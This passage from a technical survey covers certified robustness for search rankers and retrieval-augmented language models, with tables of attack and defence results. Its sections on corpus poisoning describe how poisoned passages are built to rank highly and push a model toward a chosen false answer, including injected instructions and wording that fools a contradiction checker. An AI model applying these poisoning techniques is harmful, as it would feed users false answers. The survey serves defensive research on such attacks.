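|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| BERT, trained on examples of another attack | 57.1% | 31.0% |
| BERT, 30% masked | 64.3% | 38.1% |
| BERT, 60% masked | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| BERT, 90% masked | 11.9% | 23.8% |
| BGE, no defence | 97.6% | 35.7% |
| BGE, 60% masked | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| BGE, 90% masked | 0% | 0% |

Heavy masking worked best here, but masking at 30% and 60% protected BERT against PRADA slightly less well than ordinary training on attack examples. The reported percentages are consistent with about 42 attacks per cell, so differences of a few points mean little.

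The measured effect on BERT is a fall from 78.6% to between 23.8% and 38.1%, depending on how much of the text RobustMask hides. This is a fairer summary than the reported fall from 57.4% to 16.7%, which isn't in these results. The 57.4% is CertDR's figure for certified passages, which counts any rise in rank on a different set of queries. *RobustMask* gives the 16.7% in its introduction but in none of its tables.

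The tests with inserted text go far beyond what any certificate covers. Liu and colleagues put the query at the start of a passage and cut the same number of words from the end. This shifts the remaining words, so the passage differs from the original at almost every position. Δ is then close to 1, and even the corrected theorem would guarantee nothing.

The test used only existing attacks. An attacker who knows about the masking could repeat the query's words several times in the page, so that more of the masked copies would contain at least one of those words.

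Masking appears to reduce ordinary search quality less than synonym swaps do. On MS MARCO passages, Liu and colleagues report an MRR@10 of 0.343 for their BERT ranker, 0.341 after training with 60% of the words masked, and 0.319 with CertDR. They attribute the small loss to the test passages having no masks, which suggests that they measured the 0.341 on whole passages rather than by averaging over masked copies. On TREC DL 2019, where they varied the number of copies, the averaged ranker was usually slightly worse than the original. Averaging also takes more computation, because the ranker had to process each candidate 50 to 200 times in those tests.

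### Attacks outside both guarantees

Both methods assume a fixed query. If a person mistypes the query or a program rewrites it before searching, the scores of all the documents change, including those in the top k. Wu and colleagues leave altered queries to future work.

The two proofs also don't cover new documents. Both start from a text already in the collection and limit how far its score can rise. A new page has no earlier score, and its author chooses every word. The section on retrieval for language models discusses certificates for inserted passages.

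Both methods certify only the neural ranker's ordering of a fixed set of candidates, which leaves another gap at the first stage of the search. Suppose BM25 puts a page at position 150 and passes on the first 100, so neither test considers the page. If its author adds a few of the query's words, BM25 may move it into the first 100, and the neural ranker may then put it first. The page also displaces another candidate, and if that document was in the top k, the top k changes even when the edited page ranks low. To close this gap in the same way, a search engine would need a limit on the score of every document in the collection, which for MS MARCO means 8.8 million passages per query.

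## Retrieval for language models: certifying the answer when passages are corrupted

A language model often answers a question with the help of a search engine. The search again produces a list, but the user mainly reads the answer that the model writes from it. Another kind of certificate can therefore prove that the answer is still right even when some items on the list are bad.

The technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has three steps:

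1. A retriever compares the question's embedding with those of all the passages in a collection.
2. It picks the k most similar passages, often ten.
3. The system puts the passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

This lets the model use facts that are newer than its training data. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and ChatGPT's search all use the technique.

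### Why new documents escape limits on edits

The exclusion guarantees for text search cover only edits to existing documents. Suppose the tenth passage for a question has a similarity of 0.80 and no permitted edit adds more than 0.20. A passage at 0.50 then stays out of the top ten. But someone who adds a new passage can begin it with the question itself, which brings the two embeddings close together and can raise the similarity above 0.80.

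A better bound on the encoder wouldn't solve this, because a search system has to retrieve new documents that match a question well, and a false document can match it as well as a true one.

### Corpus poisoning

Adding such texts to a collection is called corpus poisoning. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The inserted text has to rank among the top k for that question and make the model give the false answer. The attacker writes a separate part for each purpose and joins the two. An attacker who can't examine the retriever can use the question itself as the part meant to rank highly.

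The attack was tested on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries with a collection of 2,681,468 texts. Inserting five texts per question, about 0.0002% of the collection, made the language model give the attacker's chosen false answer 97% of the time. The attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the language model. Paraphrasing and filters for unnatural text did not stop the attack.

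A later attack, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one text per question. The text states that the correct answer is outdated and that the latest data confirms the false one. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini with ten search results per question, and it answered 66.6% of a sample of Natural Questions correctly. Replacing the first result with a repeated instruction to give a false answer reduced accuracy to 31.2%.

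Retrievers still return such texts. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested a small version of BGE on two collections of scientific and medical texts. Five inserted texts per question were enough to reach the top ten for 98.8% to 100% of questions.

The best figures for recent language models come from tests with a defence switched on. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B gave the false answer at most 9% of the time under four attacks. They give no undefended rate for either model, so the effect of the defence is unclear. Without a defence, the older Mistral-7B gave the false answer for 18% to 48% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

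### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence with a certificate for this setting. In its threat model, the attacker knows the whole system, including the defence and the user's question, and may insert up to k′ passages among the k retrieved. The inserted passages can contain anything and take any position, but the others keep their text and relative order.

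In an ordinary system, all the passages go into one prompt, so an instruction in one of them can override the rest. RobustRAG instead has the model answer the question from each passage separately, or reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help, and then combines the answers. A corrupted passage can change only the answer drawn from it, just as a patch can change only the votes from the parts of an image it touches.

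When the possible answers are fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice test, the system can take a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and k is 10. Passages 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 lead the model to answer "Everest", passages 3 and 7 lead it to answer "K2", and passages 6 and 10 don't help. Each passage an attacker inserts pushes the lowest-ranked remaining one off the list and can add a vote for K2.

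| Inserted passages | Clean votes for Everest | Clean votes for K2 | K2 after the attack, at most | Everest certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | No |

With two bad passages, Everest still wins by at least five votes to four, whatever the bad passages contain. In general, the answer is certain if its lead among the k − k′ highest-ranked clean passages is larger than k′.

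An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is stronger because they can choose which votes to remove. Rewriting two of the passages that support Everest would produce a tie at four votes each. On a multiple-choice benchmark with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG certified 71% of questions against one inserted passage and 59% against one rewritten passage.

These certificates start from clean search results, which a deployed system may not have. The system can still certify an answer from corrupted results, but the answer needs a larger lead. Suppose two of the ten retrieved passages are corrupted. At worst, both voted for the leading answer, and the two passages they pushed out would have voted for the runner-up. If the leader is more than four votes ahead, the clean results would have given the same answer.

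### Combining answers in free text

Voting fails when the model answers in its own words, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

The first counts how many answers contain each keyword. The system discards keywords whose count is below three or a fifth of the number of answers, whichever is lower. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

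To certify the result, Xiang and colleagues count the keywords in the clean answers. Some keywords are common enough to stay whatever the attacker does, and some are too rare to reach the threshold even with the attacker's help. The attacker decides whether the rest stay, so the procedure runs the model on every combination of them and keeps the worst result. For example, with nine clean answers and one corrupted one, the threshold is two. If no clean answer mentions "Fuji", the corrupted answer can't make it reach the threshold.

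However, the printed procedure omits a condition that the certificate needs to be valid, which is that the threshold must be higher than the number of bad answers. Suppose only four clean passages produce an answer. One bad answer brings the total to five, and the threshold falls to one. "Fuji" now passes on the bad answer alone, but the procedure never considers it because it checks only keywords from clean answers. This finding comes from a new check of the algorithm, not a published correction, and the code used in the experiments may already include the condition.

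The second method builds the answer one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds these up across passages. No probability exceeds 1, so each bad passage can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1. If "Everest" leads by 4.1, two bad passages can't stop the system from choosing it. For longer texts, when the lead is small, the system can also use the token the model would choose with no passages, which the attacker can't influence. The certificate then has to cover every text these choices could produce.

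### Certified and clean accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per benchmark, with ten passages from Google Search for each question and one inserted passage. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Benchmark and method | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 79% | 78% | 69% |
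| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, token by token | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, token by token | 57% | 53% | 36% |

For 69 of the 100 multiple-choice questions, the answer is provably correct whatever the inserted passage contains. With so few questions, the true rate could be about nine points higher or lower. But the proof for each question has no sampling error, because the model always picks its most probable token and so gives the same output every time.

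Clean accuracy drops only slightly, but free-text answers are much harder to certify. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5, where the certified rate was 70% for multiple choice and 37% to 38% for keywords. The certified rate for multiple choice with Mistral-7B stayed above 50% when three of the ten passages were inserted.

Xiang and colleagues also certified short biographies, which another language model scored from 0 to 100. The guaranteed scores for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B were between 42 and 51, while the ordinary systems scored 78 and 72 without an attack. Two other scores are estimates rather than certificates because they came from a random sample of the possible biographies.

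RobustRAG performs much better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. On RealtimeQA, an injected instruction cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 1% without a defence, but accuracy stayed at 64% with the keyword method. Generating separate answers made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

### Using the ranking as a sign of trust

RobustRAG gives the votes of the first-ranked and tenth-ranked passages equal weight. Shen and colleagues, who include three of RobustRAG's developers, argue that this wastes information. Search engine developers have fought spam for more than two decades, so an attacker should find it harder to reach first place than tenth.

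ReliabilityRAG also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several groups tie for largest, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In an example with five documents, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie, and the system keeps {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks higher than document 5. The language model then writes the final answer from the full text of those documents rather than from keywords, which helps with long answers.

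If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are bad, the largest group is the set of good documents. The good documents all agree, so they form a group containing more than half of the documents. Every bad document contradicts every good one, so any group with a bad document contains only bad ones and is smaller.

If the checker makes mistakes, the guarantee holds only with some probability. The theorem allows up to a fifth of the documents to be bad and assumes that the checker's errors are independent. For ten documents, two of which are bad, one choice of the theorem's constants permits error rates of about 3% on pairs of good documents and 23% on pairs with one good and one bad document. But the theorem applies only when the list is "large enough", so it gives no figure for ten documents. In simulations with error rates of 5% on good pairs and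 20% or 40% on mixed pairs, bad documents rarely got through until more than about three in ten documents were bad.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because an attacker can look for wording that fools the checker on every good document at once. Shen and colleagues tested a document that made the model answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The checker rarely detects a contradiction between that answer and "A". When the bad document was ranked first, it reached the final selection for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, since the model often chose A anyway. But the theorem doesn't rule out a better attack of this kind, whereas RobustRAG's proofs hold whatever a bad passage contains.

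Both theorems use the ranking only to break ties. The ranking matters more in a second version for long lists, which draws small random samples of documents and favours those near the top. With 50 documents and the weights that Shen and colleagues used, the first document has 10% of the total weight and the bottom 25 together have less than 7%. One bad document in first place is therefore a greater threat than bad documents in all of the bottom 25 places.

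The following table shows measured accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and one malicious instruction:

| | No attack | Bad document first | Bad document tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The sampling version is weaker when the attacker's passage ranks at the top. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked fiftieth. RobustRAG resisted the first-place attack better.

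### Two methods from 2026

Tan and colleagues' PRA-RAG certifies an embedding rather than an answer. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 groups of three, and looks for a group whose embedding is close to more than half of the others. The model then uses a weighted average of that group's embeddings. If more than half of the groups contain no corrupted passage, the proof limits the angle by which an attack can turn the selected group's embedding. One corrupted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the proof no longer applies.

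The bounds are also loose. For GPT-5-mini, the average bound was between about 52 and 71 degrees, and for another model it reached 134 degrees. Embeddings at right angles have a cosine similarity of zero, so a rotation of 60 or 70 degrees could change the meaning of the text completely. The certificate therefore doesn't account for the low attack rates measured in tests.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document shifts the internal state of a separate language model and remove the outliers. They prove that the remaining documents are all clean if fewer than half were corrupted and the corrupted ones are far enough from the clean ones in that model's internal space. The second condition is an assumption about the attacker's text, like ReliabilityRAG's assumption about contradictions. Other recent defences have no proof. *ShieldRAG* (2026), for example, searches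 again for evidence on each candidate answer.

### What could justify the cap

All these proofs assume a cap on the number of bad passages among the k retrieved. A cap on bad texts in the whole collection would not be enough, because the retriever picks the passages that best match the question, and attackers write theirs to match. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, five texts among 2.7 million could have filled half of a ten-passage list.

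The 2026 stress test suggests that this happens in practice. On the scientific collection, where most queries have a single relevant text, five inserted texts cut the retriever's ranking score from 0.713 to 0.269, or 38% of its former value. A relevant text that drops from first place to sixth keeps 36% of its score, so in most cases all five inserted texts probably ranked above the relevant one. None of the certificates in this section holds when five of the ten passages are bad.

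Even a smaller number of corrupted passages may be too many, because uncorrupted passages often don't help answer the question. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of their search results contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the benchmark. If three of ten passages support the right answer, three corrupted ones can give a wrong answer equal support. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that defences like RobustRAG need many retrieved documents that can each answer the question alone, and that real retrievers rarely supply them.

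Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that RobustRAG protects only the step after retrieval, and they leave the retriever to future work. They argue that when bad passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone, so no method of combining answers could guarantee it. They also argue that a small cap on bad passages is realistic in web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. A proof against a single bad passage is still worth having, they say, because one bad page can do harm, as when Google's AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza. Tan and colleagues add that large-scale poisoning is expensive.

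The impossibility argument is sound, but it only justifies assuming some cap and doesn't show that any real system stays within it. The web search argument depends on how well spam filters and site reputation work, and nobody has proved a bound for either. The word-swap attack on text search got past a spam detector about four times in five. Reputation is harder to fake, but a company's shared documents or an open forum may have no such signal. Shen and colleagues accept that search rank may not indicate trust outside web search, and suggest other signals such as citation counts or an author's seniority.

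A system could make the cap easier to justify by taking at most one passage from each website or account. An attacker would then need to control several sources that all rank highly, instead of publishing several pages on one site. This would not prove that the cap holds, since one person can own many sites, but an operator can estimate the cost of acquiring them.

A retriever is harder to certify when it returns a list of documents than when it returns only one. Pathmanathan and colleagues split each document into fragments, search with many combinations of fragments, and return the documents that appear most often in the results. If few fragments are bad, this kind of majority vote can guarantee which document comes first. They note that the guarantee disappears for a longer list, because a bad document can collect enough votes for a lower place without ever coming first. Returning only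 one document would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful. Even then, the guarantee would cover only documents with a few bad fragments, so it would not cover a new document inserted by an attacker, who writes every fragment.

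## Guaranteeing an unchanged set or an unchanged order

Most of the certificates so far let the list change, as long as one item or a certain number of items stays in it. An unchanged set or order is harder to guarantee because an attacker needs much less to change it. To push one label out of the top k, an attacker has to lift k rivals above it, and those rivals have to share the available probability. To change the set or the order, the attacker only has to get one outsider to overtake one member or two neighbours to swap places.

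### From pairs to sets and orders

Under Gaussian smoothing, a label with probability p_i stays ahead of one with probability p_j for every perturbation with an l2 size below

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)).

The set is safe as long as no outsider overtakes any member. Of all the pairs of a member and an outsider, the labels at positions k and k + 1 are closest together, so the set radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_k) − Φ⁻¹(p_{k+1})).

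The order is unchanged if every neighbouring pair, from positions 1 and 2 down to positions k and k + 1, keeps its order, so the order radius is the smallest of those k pair radii. Labels further apart need no separate check, because their radius is the sum of the radii of the neighbouring pairs between them.

Leino and Fredrikson describe another way to get a set radius, which is to compute the membership radius of each of the top k labels and take the smallest. Both ways give the same result when, for example, five labels have probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 and the system returns three.

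| Guarantee | Pair that decides it | Holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the top three | first and second | 0.075σ |
| Set of the top three | third and fourth | 0.10σ |
| Second label stays in the top three | second and fourth | 0.18σ |
| First label stays in the top three | first and fourth | 0.26σ |
| At least two of the three stay | second and fifth | 0.30σ |

With σ = 0.5, the order radius is about 0.04 in l2 norm, which an attacker can reach by changing one greyscale pixel by ten brightness steps out of 255.

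Neighbouring labels in this list are all 0.05 apart in probability, but the first two are the easiest to swap because the radius depends on the gap after applying Φ⁻¹, which stretches differences between small probabilities. The neighbours with the smallest gap in probability are therefore not always the easiest to swap.

No one can improve the set or order radius from the label probabilities alone. For any neighbouring pair, as in the earlier example with labels A, B and C, some base model consistent with those probabilities makes the pair swap just beyond its radius. The sharing argument doesn't help here because there is only one rival.

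The order radius gets smaller as the list gets longer. The three neighbouring radii in the example add up to 0.26σ, the radius between the first label and the fourth, so the smallest can be at most a third of that. In a list of ten, the smallest is at most a tenth of the radius between the first label and the eleventh. That radius is also limited, because with 100,000 noisy copies even a label that never appears has an upper bound of about 0.00007 on its probability. The most favourable spread of probabilities then gives an order radius of about 0.18σ for ten labels. With that spread, the first label has a probability of about 0.40 and provably stays in the top ten up to about 1.77σ.

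Sampling error also hurts these guarantees more, since it takes the same bite out of a much smaller gap. These are the radii for the five-label example with a permitted error of 0.001, divided among a lower and an upper bound for each label:

| Noisy copies | First label in the top three | Set | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling error | 0.26σ | 0.10σ | 0.075σ |
| 100,000 | 0.24σ | 0.08σ | 0.06σ |
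| 10,000 | 0.20σ | 0.04σ | 0.025σ |
| 1,000 | 0.09σ | none | none |

### The same rule for scores

A simpler rule applies to search engines because they rank by scores. If an attack can change each score by at most e, and the scores at positions k and k + 1 differ by more than 2e, the top k will contain the same items after the attack.

Suppose each score changes by at most e. If the k-th score exceeds the (k + 1)-th by more than 2e, the top-k set stays the same, because every member keeps at least the k-th score minus e, and every other item reaches at most the (k + 1)-th score plus e, which is lower. If every neighbouring pair down to positions k and k + 1 is more than 2e apart, the order of the top k also stays the same, by the same argument.

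In *PAGR*, Wang and Wu (2026) restate the set version for retrieval systems that supply facts to a language model. They recommend reporting the margin at the boundary of the list as a measure of robustness. They note that the rule doesn't show the retrieved items are the right ones, since a systematically biased encoder can be perfectly stable.

The rule becomes a certificate only with a proven value for e, and *PAGR* doesn't derive one that holds against an attacker. RetrievalGuard's limit on how far an averaged query embedding can move would provide one. If a score is the inner product of the query's embedding with a stored embedding of length at most 1, the score can't change by more than the query's embedding moves.

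The five documents from the first section score 0.90, 0.70, 0.66, 0.50 and 0.47. The third scores 0.16 above the fourth, so the top three are guaranteed to keep the same members under perturbations of size up to 0.10σ. The second and third are only 0.04 apart, so the order is guaranteed only up to 0.025σ.

The 2e rule can be far too cautious, though, because it assumes that one attack can lower the second document's score by e while raising the third's by e. If the two texts are nearly identical, their scores move together, and the gap between those scores changes by at most the distance between the texts' embeddings times the distance the query moves. If those embeddings are 0.1 apart, the pair is safe up to 0.51σ instead of 0.025σ. A good order certificate would therefore bound the difference between each pair of scores instead of bounding each score separately.

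### Letting the length of the set vary

Leino and Fredrikson use a separate bound for each pair. They wanted a guarantee that becomes easier to satisfy as the list gets longer, as top-k accuracy does. The ordinary set guarantee doesn't, because the first label can be secure while the second is not. Under their relaxed top-K robustness, an input passes if the set of its top k labels is unchanged within the radius for at least one k from 1 to K.

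The test for an l2 radius ε works as follows:

1. For each pair of labels, compute a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the difference between their two logits can change as the input moves.
2. For a given k, take each label in the top k and subtract from its logit the highest value that any outsider could reach, counting ε times the pair's constant as the outsider's possible gain.
3. The smallest of these differences is the margin for that k. If it is positive, the set of the top k is safe.
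4. Repeat for every k up to K and keep the largest margin. If none is positive, the model rejects the input.

(As printed, the definition would allow a different k for each attack. The test proves the stronger property, with one k that works for all of them.)

The method needs no noisy copies of the input and takes little more computation than one run of the network. It calculates the Lipschitz constants by multiplying limits for the separate layers, which can greatly overestimate how fast the whole network's output changes. Leino and Fredrikson therefore train the network with the test built in.

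They tested it at an l2 radius of 0.141 on EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land use), CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. An image counts as a success if the true label is in the largest certified set.

| Benchmark | Largest set allowed | True label in a certified set | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 1 | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | 3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 28.1% | 64.0% |
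| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain comes from more generous scoring, as in top-k accuracy, but many of the sets also make sense. The one-label model rejected 39% of the highway images in EuroSAT, and the three-label model certified 72% of those, often with "highway" alongside a label such as "annual crop" or "residential buildings". In CIFAR-100, where the 100 labels fall into 20 groups of related labels, 78% of the certified sets stayed within a single group, although the model was not given the groups.

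A stricter variant accepts a set only if it falls within a group the designer has approved. On EuroSAT, this variant certified 81.9% when it allowed confusion with highways and rivers and between two kinds of cropland, about halfway between the one-label and three-label results.

The k that passes depends on the input, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a fixed list. A search page that shows ten results may get a certificate for only the first four. Two nearby inputs can also get certificates for different lengths, so a user might see one label before an attack and three after it. The shorter set would be part of the longer one, so the answers would be consistent but not identical. The certificate also doesn't cover the order within the set.

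### Returning more items at near-ties

Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, let the list grow instead. Their "inflated top-k" always includes the usual top k and adds items when the scores around position k are nearly tied.

Its central property is that, for any two lists of scores less than ε apart in l2 distance, the two inflated lists share at least k items. The method returns exactly k items whenever the scores at positions k and k + 1 differ by at least ε/√2. Guaranteeing an identical set would require twice that margin. The smaller margin is enough because, if the change in scores brings two items close together or swaps them, the second list grows to include both.

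In the five-document example with k = 2 and ε = 0.06, the method returns three documents, because the second and third are only 0.04 apart. Liang and colleagues prove that no other method that has this property and meets two natural conditions returns exactly k items more often.

Their theorem covers the removal of a single training point. If removing a point moves the scores by less than ε for all but a fraction δ of the points, then the lists before and after the removal have at least k items in common, for all but the same fraction. They tested it on ratings of 17,770 films by random samples of 1,000 Netflix users. Removing one user changed the ordinary top 20 in 12% of cases on average, and in 85% of cases for the worst sample. With the inflated list, which had 21.2 films on average, the lists before and after had fewer than 20 films in common in 0.9% of cases on average and 3.8% for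 the worst sample.

A companion method returns several possible rankings and guarantees that the two collections share at least one ranking. In a simulation with five items, it returned 1.76 rankings on average and cut the failure rate from 17.6% to 1.6%.

An attacker who can tamper with the data won't stop at one random point. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied rankings of chatbots built from people's votes between pairs of answers. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing five well-chosen ones or reversing three was enough to change the top model. The theorem of Liang and colleagues allows a share δ of the data points to be exceptions, and an attacker would look for exactly those. (For a plain count of votes δ is zero, so the theorem covers the loss of any single vote.)

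The property behind the theorem holds whatever changed the scores, so it could also protect against an altered input. This use appears to be unpublished, but it suits label probabilities well. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can move at most a share 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1 of the total probability from some labels to others, so the l2 distance between the old and new probabilities is at most √2 times that share, however many labels there are.

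In the five-label example, an attack of 0.12σ can move a share of 0.048. The third and fourth labels are 0.05 apart, so the inflated list for the original image has exactly three labels. The attack may swap the third and fourth labels because it exceeds the set radius of 0.10σ. The system would then return both, so its answer would still contain all three original labels, possibly with extra ones. A real version would need to allow for sampling error, and it still would not protect the order.

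### Shares and averages are not certificates

Some recent measures of ranking stability resemble certified radii but measure how many changes are harmful instead of ruling out all harmful changes. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) starts with an item's attributes, such as a basketball player's season statistics, and a range of reasonable changes to them. Local stability is the share of that range, by volume, in which the item provably moves by no more than a chosen number of places. To be conservative, the definition does not count towards this share any change that is at least as large in every attribute as some harmful change.

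Campbell and Moskovitch prove that no fast algorithm can compute the exact boundary of this stable zone unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The practical method samples changes instead. With the settings used in the experiments, a check takes about 15,000 samples and gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of the changes inside the estimated zone are harmful.

In a ranking of players for the 2023–24 season, Nikola Jokić came first, but his local stability for keeping that exact place was only 0.02. Ten more points, added to the 2,085 he scored that season, and slightly lower figures for rebounds, assists, steals and blocks would have put him second. A ranking of computer science departments was much more stable. Carnegie Mellon kept first place under every sampled change, and each of the top ten had a stability above 0.5 for moving at most three places.

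These figures help judge whether noise in the data could explain a ranking. They offer little assurance against an attacker, who would search for the 5% of changes that do harm. The measure also covers changes to only one item at a time, while an altered query changes every score at once.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, use an average in a similar way. A saliency map scores each input feature by how strongly it affects a prediction, and people usually look only at the highest scores. They define the "thickness" of a top-k list as the average gap between listed and unlisted features over many altered inputs, and train models to increase it. This training makes attacks harder in their tests. But the average gap can be positive even if some altered inputs reverse the ranking, and the measure ignores the order within the list.

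### Limiting how far a ranking can move

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gives a worst-case guarantee that allows some change in the output. The method works for any output with a distance defined on it, such as an image or a box around a face. It runs the base model on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

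To certify an l2 radius, find a distance R such that, after any permitted attack, more than half of the outputs still lie within R of the original answer. The new answer then lies within 2R of the old one:

1. After the attack, the ball of radius R around the old answer contains more than half of the outputs.
2. The new answer is the centre of the smallest ball with at least half of them, so that ball's radius is at most R.
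3. The two balls together hold more than all of the outputs, so they must overlap.
4. Going from one centre to a shared point and on to the other centre covers at most R + R.

Finding the smallest ball is hard in general, and a quick approximation raises the limit to 3R. In the main test, on a face detector, the typical certified box overlapped the original by at least 80% for l2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

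Kumar and Goldstein's theorem applies to rankings, although they didn't test it on them. The proof requires only a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders, meets both conditions.

Suppose a system ranks five documents, which form ten pairs. Of the noisy copies of the input, 70% give the usual ranking exactly, 85% reverse at most one pair, and 95% reverse at most two. Call the rankings within a given number of reversals of the usual one a ball. By the half-space argument, if a ball contains more than Φ(‖δ‖/σ) of the outputs before an attack of size ‖δ‖, it still contains more than half of them afterward.

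| l2 size of the attack | Share the ball must hold | R | Pairs that may be reversed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0σ | 84% | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5σ | 93% | 2 | 4 |

These radii are much larger than those in the five-label example, but the guarantee soon becomes hard to use. Reversing two pairs can move the first document to third place or the fourth to second. A swap at the top of the list adds as much to the distance as one at the bottom, so even a limit of two reversed pairs guarantees neither the first result nor the set of the top three.

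For sets, one could use the overlap measure from the face experiment. If R corresponds to one replaced item in a list of ten, the theorem guarantees that at least eight of the original ten stay, but the same R guarantees nothing for a list of three.

### Certifying the order directly

The closest published result to an order certificate comes from work on saliency maps. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that the pair radius at the start of this section holds for any scores between 0 and 1 that a system averages over Gaussian noise, even if the scores aren't votes and don't add up to one. A search engine could therefore obtain set and order radii by averaging each document's relevance score over noisy versions of the query's embedding.

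Levine and colleagues instead used the theorem to certify overlap, guaranteeing that at least i of the top k entries stay if the score at position i is far enough above the score at position 2k − i. This condition is one position stricter than necessary. Comparing position i with position 2k − i + 1 is enough, because if fewer than i entries stay, one of the first i must have fallen behind an entry at position 2k − i + 1 or lower. When i = k, so that the whole set must stay, the printed condition compares a score with itself and can never certify anything, while the weaker condition gives the set radius.

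Their experiments show that such guarantees take many samples. A saliency map for an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 entries. With the usual 50 noisy copies, two scores had to differ by 0.79 for a guarantee even with no attack. With 8,192 copies, a difference of 0.06 was enough, but ordinary saliency maps still got no useful guarantee. Levine and colleagues then counted how often each entry was among the highest, instead of averaging its value, and this gave useful overlap guarantees against an l2 change of 0.03.

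By the same calculation, with 100 candidate documents, 1,000 noisy copies and a permitted error of 0.001, neighbouring scores must differ by about 0.16. Ten such gaps don't fit between 0 and 1, so no ordering of ten documents could be certified. With 10,000 copies, the required gap falls to 0.05.

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) considered authors who edit documents, and defined the robustness of a pair of documents as the smallest change to the lower-ranked one's features that lifts it above the other. For a ranker that scores documents by a weighted sum of features, this is the gap in scores divided by the length of the weight vector, so the order of a whole list is easy to certify. But the limit applies to features, such as counts of matching words, and the proof doesn't convert it into a number of edited words. Goren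 and colleagues note that such worst-case definitions are hard to use for comparing rankers, so they also introduce stability, which measures how much a fixed change to a document alters the scores and the ranking.

An exclusion guarantee also preserves the order of the top k if only pages below position k are edited and no page's score depends on the other pages. Liu and colleagues present robustness as a defence of the intended order of results, but a ranking can meet their definition even if an edit to the third result moves it above the second.

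There seems to be no published figure for how often a method can certify the order of a classifier's labels or a search engine's results.

Yet ordinary randomized smoothing could already guarantee an unchanged order, because its proof works for any kind of label, including a whole ordered list. The base model would output its top ten in order for each noisy copy, and the smoothed model would return the most frequent list. If that list has a probability p above one half, every item keeps its place for perturbations of size up to σΦ⁻¹(p). Center smoothing gives the same guarantee when R is zero, as in the first row of the table of reversed pairs.

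It is hard to get the same ten items in the same order from more than half of the copies. Suppose each of the ten neighbouring pairs, including the tenth and eleventh items, independently keeps its order under the noise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.90, the exact list appears only 35% of the time and gets no certificate. At 0.95 it appears 60% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.25σ, and at 0.99 the radius is 1.31σ. Both radii exceed the 0.18σ maximum for ranking ten labels by their probabilities. But σ would have to be small enough for the noise to leave the order unchanged, and a small σ also makes the certified perturbation small.
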